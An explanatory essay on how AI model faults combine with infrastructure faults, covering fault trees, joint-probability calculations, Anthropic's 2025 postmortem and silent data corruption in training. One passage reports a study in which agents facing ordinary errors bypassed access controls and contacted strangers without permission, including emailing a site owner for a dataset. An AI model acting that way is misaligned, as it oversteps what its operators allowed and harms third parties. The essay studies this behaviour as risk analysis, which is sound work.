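# How AI Risks Combine with Failures in Digital Infrastructure

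## What an AI system runs on

An AI system consists of a model and the software, tools and permissions through which people use it. The model is a trained program that produces text, decisions or actions from its input. To run, the system needs digital infrastructure: chips, serving software, networks, cloud services, data stores, credentials and third-party code. Either the model or the infrastructure can go wrong on its own, but some harms happen only when both go wrong together.

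Suppose an online shop gives its staff an AI assistant. A manager finds the order list too long and types "clear last year's orders off my screen". The assistant misreads this as an instruction to delete the orders and sends a delete command to the order database. Normally the command would fail, because the assistant's credential (the password, key or token that gives it access) only permits reading, and the manager would rephrase the request. But last week an engineer, hurrying to finish another job, changed a storage setting so that the credential can also delete live records. As a result, the command deletes the orders.

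A reviewer who tested only the assistant would report an occasional misreading with trivial consequences, and one who checked only the database would report an overly broad permission on an account that nobody had abused. Both would be right, but neither would warn the shop that it could lose a year of orders. This is an example of compound risk, which is risk from two or more faults whose joint probability or joint harm differs from what separate assessments imply.

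### One request, layer by layer

The manager's sentence passes through several systems before it reaches the database. The network carries it from the shop to a data centre, and a wrong entry in the internet's address system can keep it from arriving. A sign-in service then checks the sender's credential, which may have expired. Next, a load balancer picks one of many servers to handle the request, and a bad routing rule can make it pick one that engineers set up for a different job.

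These faults are mundane and turn up together. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and reproduces one automated alert in full. The alert lists 52 failed calls to another service, 13 timeouts, six sign-in failures from expired client keys and three calls to ChatGPT that failed at the load balancer. The engineer on duty has to work out from this list which layer to repair.

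On the chosen server, the serving software groups the request with other users' requests, passes it to the model and assembles the reply. A bug in this software can garble the reply even when the model has not changed. The chips do the arithmetic, and a defective chip may return a slightly wrong number and keep running. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The server loads them from a stored file, and it may load an old copy or one that somebody has altered.

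Many assistants also look things up before they answer, and the weak point there is the data store they search. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an example from its collection of 150 incidents. A company's search index matched questions to documents by converting both into lists of numbers. A scheduled job reconverted the documents with a newer program, but questions still went through the old one. The average similarity between a question and the documents it retrieved fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The index kept returning documents, and for nine days the model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material, until a user complained.

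An assistant also uses tools, which are programs it can call to do things such as edit the order database. A supplier may change the format of a tool's replies, or a tool may stop responding or have more permissions than the job requires. In eight of the ten timeout incidents that Paul and Nandy examined, a single slow tool cut the throughput of the whole system by 60 to 80% within minutes.

Safety checks can sit at several points along the route, often as separate programs that screen the request or the proposed action. When a check times out, the system must either block the item being screened or let it through unchecked. If designers choose to let it through, heavy traffic can disable the protection by making checks time out.

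An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. It may go through the later layers dozens of times for a single request, and it could encounter a fault each time.

Many of these faults are silent, meaning they change results without stopping the system or raising an error. Silent degradation accounted for 51% of Paul and Nandy's incidents and took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The usual health checks measure whether a component is running and how fast it responds, and in the nine-day case every component was running. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. This difference may be partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

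The 51% describes reported problems in systems with at least two interacting AI components, not AI failures in general. Paul and Nandy drew 97 of their reports from open-source projects and 53 from a small number of companies.

### Faults, barriers and risk

A fault is a defect or wrong behaviour in one part of a system, whether or not it causes harm. The assistant's misreading and the database permission are both faults. Engineering standards often use the word more narrowly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a standard that uses "fault" only for an error that appears in software, and "failure" for when the system can no longer perform its required function within limits. The wider sense suits AI better because a model can behave wrongly even when its code contains no errors.

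A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker or an AI agent do something it should not be able to do. A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves working software in an unintended and often unsafe state. The two overlap. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *misconfiguration* as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities, and notes that NIST generally counts configuration issues as vulnerabilities themselves. It defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The word "trigger" is useful for AI systems because it covers harm that nobody intended. At the shop, an assistant with no ill intent triggered a weakness that had been there for a week, without any attacker involved.

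A barrier is anything that stops a harmful action or limits its effect, such as a permission limit, network isolation or a separate backup. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by the physician Cook on accidents in fields such as transport, health care and power generation, observes that hazards drive people to build defences. The read-only credential was the shop's barrier, and a backup in a separate account would have been another.

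Khlaaf uses safety engineers' definitions of hazard and risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. Risk is an assessment of how likely the hazard is to become reality and how severe the result would be. In the shop, the hazard is an assistant that misreads requests while holding a credential that can delete live records. The probability depends largely on how often the assistant misreads requests, and the severity depends on what the credential permits and whether a backup exists. In most companies, the information needed to judge probability and the information needed to judge severity are held by different people.

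The professional split between safety and security makes this worse. Khlaaf describes safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. Whoever evaluates the model would naturally handle the misreading, while whoever runs security would handle the permission. In Khlaaf's view, when harm is the main concern, a safety assessment can often cover security threats too, since a threat can count as a kind of hazard.

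### Three ways two faults combine

A fault in the infrastructure can cause a fault in the AI system. Khlaaf cites a case in which a "Not a Number" error, the value a program produces when a calculation has no valid result, passed from the infrastructure into a model's behaviour and caused uncontrolled acceleration. Such causes undermine the assumption of independence, that one fault does not change the probability of the other. In Paul and Nandy's sample, failures in retrieving documents multiplied errors in the model's subsequent text by 2.3. An AI system can also cause faults in the infrastructure, as when an agent repeats a failing call so many times that it uses up the capacity of a service other programs rely on.

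One fault can also remove the barrier that would have contained the other. In the shop example, the two faults may be independent, because an engineer's haste in setting a permission does not make an assistant more likely to misread a sentence. But the wrong permission turns what would have been an error message into a year of lost orders. Anyone who looks for compound risk only in correlations can easily miss this.

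One cause can also produce both faults, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a model server and its safety filter use the same software library, one bad update could corrupt the answers and disable the filter at the same time. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) describes a case from outside AI. In 2004, a water pipe for the cooling plant broke and flooded a telecommunications site in Rome. The water knocked out the main power supply and also kept the backup generators from starting. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in desks, and the city's power distributor lost its remote monitoring and control.

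These cases are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Checking the quality of retrieved documents before the model reads them can break a causal link. It would not have helped the shop, which needed a narrower permission or a backup, or Rome, which needed its generators out of the flood's reach. Real events can fit more than one description. The Rome flood, for example, was a common cause that did its damage partly by removing a barrier.

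*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes similar distinctions for disasters on a far larger scale. It separates failures that propagate from failures that share a cause, then examines which safeguards remain. It also cautions that the risk across a whole system may equal the sum of the risks from its parts. The same is true in small cases. If the engineer had loosened the permission on an empty test database, the shop would have had two faults at once but no significant compound risk.

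### Where the idea comes from

Reliability engineers use spare parts to protect against failure. A second pump is valuable because two pumps seldom wear out on the same day, and engineers can measure how often each one does. This reasoning doesn't hold for software. Khlaaf explains that software failures are systematic rather than random, meaning that they have a definite cause that persists until somebody changes the design. A second copy of a faulty program therefore adds very little protection, because it will fail on the same input as the original.

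Research on interdependent infrastructure extended the focus from individual parts to whole networks. In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) started from events in which trouble in one service spread to others, such as the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis. They argued that no one can adequately understand one infrastructure in isolation from the rest, a passage that Lewis and Petit quote with approval in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*. Their framework sorts dependencies into four classes, and AI systems have all of them. A data centre needs electricity (physical), and an assistant needs information from a database (cyber). Two servers may share a building (geographic), and a spending decision in one department may leave a service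 in another underfunded (logical).

Earlier versions of the three combinations appear in the same literature. *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Gillette, Fisher and colleagues) defines a cascading failure as a disruption in one infrastructure that causes a disruption in another, and a common-cause failure as the simultaneous disruption of several by one event. It also describes an escalating failure, in which one disruption makes an independent one worse, as when a transport failure delays the crew sent to repair a burst water pipe. Escalation follows the same logic as the loss of a barrier but is broader, since it includes anything that slows recovery.

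Stergiopoulos and colleagues report that failures cascade between infrastructures more often than people expected, but rarely reach a system four or five steps from the origin. Those statistics come from media reports of failures in power, telecommunications and similar sectors, so they may not apply to software, where thousands of systems can be one step from a fault in a shared library.

Climate research has developed similar ideas. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) describes disasters that arise from a combination of drivers. In one type, called "preconditioned", an earlier condition aggravates the impact of a later hazard, as when heavy rain falls on soil that is already saturated. Dry soil would have absorbed much of the water, so the earlier wet weather had in effect removed a barrier. The boundaries between types are deliberately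 soft because some events belong to more than one.

Recent writing on AI has borrowed from these fields to discuss systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that European law uses the term without a clear understanding of it. The term appears in both the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. According to the paper, the legislation in places reduces the source of the risk to specific capabilities of the most advanced models, though the older Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. If the definition is that narrow, it would exclude the shop's accident, since a mediocre model with permission to delete was enough to cause it.

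*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, begins with everything a model depends on. This "AI supply chain" runs from training data and weights through software libraries and serving systems to hardware, cloud providers and update channels. A compromise anywhere in it can expose otherwise unconnected organisations.

Thapa and colleagues work through a hypothetical case at an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a source of documents that the operator's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator, short of time, accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same bad information, which delays containment. The case involves all three combinations, because the tampered source causes the bad advice, fatigue weakens the human check, and the shared information causes errors in several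 tools at once. They point out that a conventional list of attack types would list these problems separately, under labels such as data poisoning and operator deception, and so would not explain how they became a problem for the whole grid.

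## Calculating a risk made of two faults

Listing problems separately leaves out how often they occur together and how much harm they then cause. Anyone with figures for both can calculate a compound risk by hand.

Call the model fault M and the infrastructure fault I. In the shop, M is the assistant sending a delete command that nobody asked for, and I is its credential permitting the deletion of live records. The joint probability, P(M and I), is the chance that both occur:

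P(M and I) = P(M) × P(I given M)

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance that the credential is too broad given that the assistant sends a stray command. The rule can also be written as P(I) × P(M given I), because both products give the probability that the two faults occur together.

If the faults are independent, P(I given M) equals P(I), and the joint probability is P(M) × P(I). This is convenient for a company because its model testers and security team can each estimate one of the numbers separately. But multiplying them ignores anything that makes the faults occur together. A company that rushes an assistant into service may spend too little time both on testing it and on setting its permissions, so the most error-prone assistants may also have the broadest credentials. Better estimates of P(M) and P(I) would not show this correlation.

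### The AND gate

Engineers often lay out such problems as a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event at the top and branches down into its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, explains the method.

The top event in the shop's tree is "a year of orders is gone". The AND gate directly below it means that this happens only if the events on every branch feeding the gate happen. The two branches are "the assistant sends a delete command" and "the credential permits deletion". Each branch could have an OR gate further down, where any one cause is enough. The stray command might come from a misread sentence or a misleading document, and the broad permission from an engineer's shortcut or a bad default setting. If the shop kept a backup, the AND gate would have a third branch, "the backup is unusable".

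According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), engineers learned from this kind of analysis that they need to consider, as well as rare single disasters, severe scenarios that arise from several likely, nearly harmless events. The shop's two branches are such events.

AND gates are also where wrongly assuming independence causes the largest errors. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) demonstrates this with an example from the nuclear handbook, a tank that a pump fills with compressed air. The tank can burst if its wall gives way, if a certain relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with any one of three other control parts. Only the last of these routes has an AND gate.

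If all the failures are independent, the tank bursts about 3.5 times in 100,000 uses. The AND gate contributes almost nothing to this rate, because it multiplies 0.0001 for the pressure switch by about 0.00016 for the other parts. Without any assumption about dependence, the rate could be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100,000. Nearly all of the possible increase comes from the AND gate, which could contribute as much as 10 in 100,000 if the switch fails only when another part does too. Ferson and colleagues conclude that "the default should be no assumption rather than an independence assumption".

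### When the harms do not add up

Separate assessments can get the joint probability wrong by treating dependent faults as independent. They can also miss the joint harm, because neither team has estimated the harm when both faults occur. Correcting one error does not correct the other. A company could know exactly how often stray commands coincide with broad credentials and still not know what a year of lost orders would cost.

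To measure the joint harm, write h10 for the harm when only M occurs, h01 for only I, h11 for both and h00 for neither. The interaction in harm is

h11 − h10 − h01 + h00

This value is the harm the two faults cause together minus the sum of the harms each causes alone. It is zero when the harms add up and positive when the combination is worse than the sum, as in the shop. It is negative when the combination is milder, as when each fault would destroy the same file, because the company can lose that file only once.

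Medical researchers use the same formula. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses it to compare patients who receive two treatments with those who receive one or neither. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls it the "interaction contrast" and argues that epidemiologists learn more from it than from a ratio measure of interaction. An additive measure also suits expected loss, which is itself a sum. The ratio version multiplies h11 by h00 and divides by the other two harms. In the shop, h00 is zero, so the ratio would be zero however many orders were lost.

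### A worked example with invented numbers

All figures in this example are invented. In any year, the assistant has a 0.02 chance of sending a stray delete command, and its credential has a 0.05 chance of being too broad. We assume that a broad credential stays broad all year, so any stray command that year would run with that credential. The stray command alone causes 10 units of harm, mostly in staff time. The broad credential alone causes 20, from an audit and a clean-up. Both together cause 5,000, and a year with neither fault has no harm.

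Two separate assessments would multiply each probability by its own harm:

- Model: 0.02 × 10 = 0.2
- Infrastructure: 0.05 × 20 = 1.0
- Total expected loss: 1.2 units a year

Calculating the joint harm starts with the probability that M and I both occur. If the two are independent, this is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The probability of M without I is then 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019, and the probability of I without M is 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049.

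Suppose instead that P(I given M) is 0.4, while P(M) and P(I) stay the same. The joint probability becomes 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, which leaves 0.012 for M alone and 0.042 for I alone.

| What happens in the year | Harm | Probability, independent | Expected loss | Probability, P(I given M) = 0.4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M only | 10 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| I only | 20 | 0.049 | 0.98 | 0.042 | 0.84 |
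| Both | 5,000 | 0.001 | 5.00 | 0.008 | 40.00 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.931 | 0 | 0.938 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 6.17 | 1 | 40.96 |

A shorter calculation gives the same totals. The interaction is 5,000 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 4,970, and the expected loss is 1.2 + 4,970 × P(M and I), which is 1.2 + 4.97 = 6.17 under independence and 1.2 + 39.76 = 40.96 with the dependence. Including the joint harm therefore raises the estimate from 1.2 to 6.17, and correcting the joint probability raises it from 6.17 to 40.96.

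The short formula also shows that separate assessments are good enough when the interaction is zero. If both faults together caused a loss of 30 units instead of 5,000, the interaction would be zero and the expected loss would be 1.2 units, regardless of how dependent the faults were.

The expected loss of 40.96 units is an average, and no single year costs that amount. With the dependence, about 938 years in 1,000 cost nothing and eight cost 5,000. A shop that could not survive a loss of 5,000 should give more weight to the 0.008 probability of that loss than to the average.

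The result also depends on the assumption that the credential stays broad all year. If it were broad for only one week, and a single stray command came at a random time that year, the command would fall in that week about one time in 52. Security teams can't do this calculation if they record how often they find a misconfiguration but not how long it lasted.

### When nobody knows the dependence

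Usually nobody has measured P(I given M). Even so, the separate probabilities set limits on the joint one:

max(0, P(M) + P(I) − 1) ≤ P(M and I) ≤ min(P(M), P(I))

The upper limit holds because two faults cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The lower limit matters only for common faults. If one were present 70% of the time and the other 60%, they would overlap at least 30% of the time. Ferson and colleagues credit the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that the limits cannot be narrowed without some information about how the faults depend on each other.

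In the example, the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.02. The expected loss therefore lies between 1.2 and 1.2 + 4,970 × 0.02 = 100.6 units, and the highest value is more than eighty times the lowest. Adding the two separate assessments gives the lowest value because it amounts to assuming either that the faults never coincide or that their combined harm is the sum of their separate harms.

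Assuming the faults are independent gives 6.17, which is close to the bottom of the range. Two rare faults hardly ever coincide by chance, so dependence can't reduce the joint probability by much, but it can raise it a great deal. Even rough knowledge of the dependence narrows the range. If an analyst is confident that each fault makes the other more likely, or at least no less likely, the range is 6.17 to 100.6. If the dependence can only be negative, the range is 1.2 to 6.17.

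A correlation coefficient can make the link between two rare faults look weaker than it is. A P(I given M) of 0.4 makes the joint fault eight times as likely as it would be if the faults were independent. Under the formula that Ferson and colleagues give for events, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.23, which many people would call weak. The highest correlation these two faults could have is about 0.62.

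### Why dependence can be positive or negative

Positive dependence can arise because AI agents improvise when something around them is broken. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page, and simulated seven kinds of ordinary error, such as a missing file or a website refusing further requests, with no attacker involved. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.85%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity, such as bypassing an access control or contacting a stranger without permission. Under the same grading method, one of 406 runs without an error (about 0.25%) included such an action.

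Errors made the runs two to three times as long, but the extra length does not explain this difference, because harmful steps also rose from 0.41 to 66.8 per 1,000 steps.

Putting these percentages straight into a company's risk calculation would be a mistake. Jha and colleagues took the error-free figure only from runs in which the agent succeeded, which may make normal behaviour look safer than it is. They also chose the errors themselves, and some errors left the agent no legitimate way to finish the task. In addition, unsafe actions are not always costly. But the gap is so large that correcting for these problems is unlikely to reverse the effect. In the worked example, by comparison, each fault makes the other only eight times as likely as usual.

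The size of the effect depends on the kind of fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. A single figure for "tool faults" would combine two different risks, because an agent that notices a fault may improvise, while one that misses it may carry on with bad data.

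Agents also vary a good deal when nothing is broken. With no fault present, a repeat of a task matched the first run's final state in just 63.3% of cases. A missing tool reduced recovery to 39.9%, and no other fault had an effect that clearly stood out from this ordinary variation. For timeouts, changed data formats and corrupted values, independence may be a reasonable approximation, although a modest effect could be hard to see when agents vary so much from run to run.

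Designers can also change the dependence between the two faults. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 openly available models to see whether the way software presents an error affects what the model does next. In one set of tests, the right response to a temporary error was to repeat the call, but when the error appeared only in the tool's reply, five of six models did so in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then built software that repeats the error in a new message, with a sentence advising the model to retry, correct the call or stop. On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another set of tasks that included silent corruption. The results suggest that part of the dependence comes from software that a company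 can rewrite, but they concern task completion, so they don't establish that the change makes agents safer.

Positive dependence can also arise for reasons unrelated to how an agent reacts, as when two services go down together because they rent from the same cloud provider.

Negative dependence arises when an infrastructure fault stops the model from acting. In one of Jha and colleagues' runs, a website refused an agent's repeated requests for a dataset. The agent tried other routes, came across the site owner's CV, emailed the owner to ask for the file and kept searching the owner's code until a time limit ended the run. If the server running the model had failed halfway through, the search would have ended sooner. For such an outage, P(M given I) may be close to zero.

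Ferson and colleagues describe a similar effect in machinery. If one of two safety systems always responds first, it takes most of the wear, so the two are less likely to wear out together than if they wore out independently.

An analyst has to specify which infrastructure fault the calculation covers. A broken website may lead an agent to improvise, while a broken connection to its model stops it altogether. If both are counted as "infrastructure failure", their opposite effects could average out, making the dependence between the infrastructure fault and the AI fault appear close to zero when it isn't in either case.

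### What uncertain numbers can decide

These figures are guesses. Few companies know whether P(M) is 0.02 or 0.002, so a result of 40.96 looks far more precise than its inputs justify. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a technique from the nuclear and aerospace industries, and they accept that its estimates for unprecedented events are subjective, hard to validate and not perfectly reproducible. They therefore split a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, record their reasons and report the likelihood in bands that are mostly a factor of ten wide. At that precision, 40.96 should be read as "tens of units", and the decimals are useful only for checking the arithmetic.

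A rough calculation can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose keeping the credential read-only would cost the shop 3 units a year. This would remove fault I and leave only an expected loss of 0.2 units from stray commands. The shop would save 1 + 4,970 × P(M and I) units a year, which is more than the cost if the joint probability is above about 0.0004. If the faults were independent, that probability would already be 0.001. The shop should therefore pay unless it has good reason to think the dependence is strongly negative. It doesn't need to know whether P(I given M) is 0.1 or 0.4.

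If the same change cost 30 units, it would be worth buying only if P(I given M) were above about 0.29. The decision would then depend on how strongly the two faults are linked, so it would make sense to measure P(I given M) before spending the money.

A backup could make the measurement unnecessary. If it reduced the loss from both faults together from 5,000 units to 100, the interaction would fall to 70, and the expected loss would lie between 1.2 and 2.6 however strongly the faults depended on each other.

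The harm figure should be checked just as carefully. If 5,000 is ten times too high, the expected loss with P(I given M) at 0.4 falls from 40.96 to 4.96. That is still about four times what the separate assessments gave, but it would no longer justify spending 30 units.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how analysts can treat an expert's probability as a degree of belief and update it as data comes in. The paper warns that experts may overestimate the chance of failures that were recently in the news.

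In another invented example, an expert puts P(I given M) at 0.4 and gives that estimate the weight of five past cases, two with a broad credential. The company then examines 20 assistants that sent stray commands and finds broad credentials on three. The combined count is five out of 25, so the estimate falls to 0.2. Although the sample is small, it nearly halves the expected loss, to 21.08 units.

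With more than two faults, analysts can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows point to each event from the events that affect its probability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses these networks for its attack scenarios, partly because they make the assumed dependencies easy to see. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes them for deciding when a risk has become too high, since new evidence about one event also changes the estimates for connected events.

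*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) prefers these networks to simpler models that treat variables as independent or only weakly related, but notes that large networks are hard to compute and to fill with numbers. Ten faults that may each be present or absent have 1,024 possible combinations. Leaving out arrows makes the work manageable, but each omitted arrow is an assumption about independence that the modeler should be able to justify.

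## Infrastructure faults that change a model's output

Infrastructure faults can cause a model to make mistakes, a link that analysts can easily overlook. In the shop example, by contrast, the assistant misread a sentence and the infrastructure only failed to stop the mistake. An outage that stops a service is obvious, but when a chip miscalculates or a server has the wrong settings, the model may keep answering fluently while its answers get worse. Users who see only the answers cannot tell where the fault lies.

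### From weights to words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, the chips use the model's weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The serving software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An error can occur at any of these steps.

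A fault can start in a model's weights. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, and flipping some of those bits changes the weight far more than flipping others. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the scale of the number) and ten for the mantissa (which holds its digits). If a weight is 0.01, flipping the last bit of the mantissa changes it by less than 0.1%, while flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 makes it 65,536 times larger, or about 655. The chip keeps calculating with the new weight because 655 is a valid number.

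Rounding can also change a model's output. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009. A 32-bit format keeps these values distinct, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format that AI developers often use, rounds both to the same value. If one part of a program works in 32 bits and another in 16, they may pick different tokens as the most probable.

Before drawing a token, the software usually limits which tokens it can pick. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. A bug at this stage can discard the most probable token even though the weights are intact and the chips have calculated every probability correctly.

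A company may run the same model on many servers with different chips and settings, so two people who type the same question can get answers from differently configured machines. A fault in one group of servers affects only the people whose requests are routed there.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults of this kind that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic, a US company, makes the Claude models and runs them on three types of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Customers use the models through Anthropic's own service or Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

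The earliest bug, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change inadvertently sent more ordinary requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

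A routing bug affected fewer than one request in a hundred until a load-balancing change made it affect up to twenty times as many. Without the bug, the change would probably have gone unnoticed. Both faults were in the infrastructure, which shows that two faults can compound even when the model is working as it should.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that had handled a user's request would probably handle the follow-up requests too. Suppose an agent needed 20 requests to finish a task during the worst hour. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, about 97% of such tasks would have included at least one misrouted request. If the routing had been perfectly sticky, only 16% of tasks would have been affected, but every request in them would have gone to the wrong server. The actual share of tasks affected was between these two figures. Stickiness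 helps to explain why some users complained of persistent problems while others saw nothing wrong.

On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

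The remaining bug goes back to at least December 2024, when engineers found that TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The program calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different operations could then rank different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

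On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that dealt with the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, and because nobody knew this, nobody could weigh the risk of removing it. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

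Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing bug appeared. Its model evaluations did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which makes the underlying fault harder to find.

Privacy controls also slowed the investigation by restricting engineers' access to the user conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially conversations that users had not reported. Symptoms differed between platforms, and the compiler bug appeared and disappeared depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

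Anthropic promised tools that would help engineers investigate complaints without weakening the privacy controls. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. It replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

Anthropic describes lower quality and reports no safety failure, so any effect on safety behaviour is an inference. There is some reason to suspect one, because refusals pass through the same sampling code as any other answer. Anthropic usually runs both safety evaluations and quality benchmarks before a change goes live, and if the benchmarks missed a drop in quality that users noticed, the safety evaluations could have missed a problem too. But a model that recovers from a stray Thai word might also recover from a stray token at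 the start of a harmful answer. Nobody has published measurements that would settle the question.

### Chips that miscalculate during training

The bugs at Anthropic changed the answers of models that had already been tested. Hardware faults during training instead change the weights before the finished model is tested. These faults can still do harm, but evaluators at least test the altered model.

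A silent fault in a chip causes what engineers call silent data corruption. It is rare on any one chip, but training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first models of that name, said the company expected such events to affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gave a more direct measurement. Google's software automatically repeated about 0.25% of training steps because they looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. The true rate could be higher, since the software repeated only the steps that looked wrong.

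ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) that a monitoring system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that rate would mean one incident about every eight days, close to Google's 2023 estimate for different hardware. Most of the incidents set off no alarm in the training software.

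All of these faults recurred on the same devices, so the incidents were not independent, but the errors were hard to reproduce. On one GPU that Lei and colleagues already knew was faulty, the same small training job went wrong in only one of 50 runs.

This makes faulty chips difficult to screen out. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that the usual synthetic tests catch fewer than 40% of defective devices. Lei and colleagues report that Nvidia's offline diagnostics catch about 70%. The two figures may refer to different tests, but both mean that a defective chip can pass. Chips also wear out. Only 25% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues traced were found before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it.

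The same team describes ten training runs that engineers started from the same saved copy of a model. In six of them, the loss, a measure of prediction error, suddenly jumped. The jumps came at different steps, whereas a software bug would typically cause them at the same point. In another case, a GPU miscounted some data and the program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct. Such faults can leave engineers searching for days or weeks for a nonexistent software bug.

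*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examined how the corruption affects the model being trained. It compared identical models trained on healthy machines and on 15 faulty ones that a cloud company had withdrawn from service. At any single step, the faults changed the gradient, which determines how the weights are adjusted, by at most 5.1%. The loss was nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty ones drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones.

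This kind of drift does not always make a model worse. When the team further trained an existing model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy machine's model no more than if the training data had come in a different order. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on one task, and the resulting model scored zero, compared with about 91% for a model trained on a healthy machine.

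These experiments mostly produced a model that was different but equally good, and occasionally one that was plainly ruined. A model that scores normally but has lost some of its safety training would be more worrying, because it would be harder to notice than a ruined one, and question-answering tests cannot rule it out.

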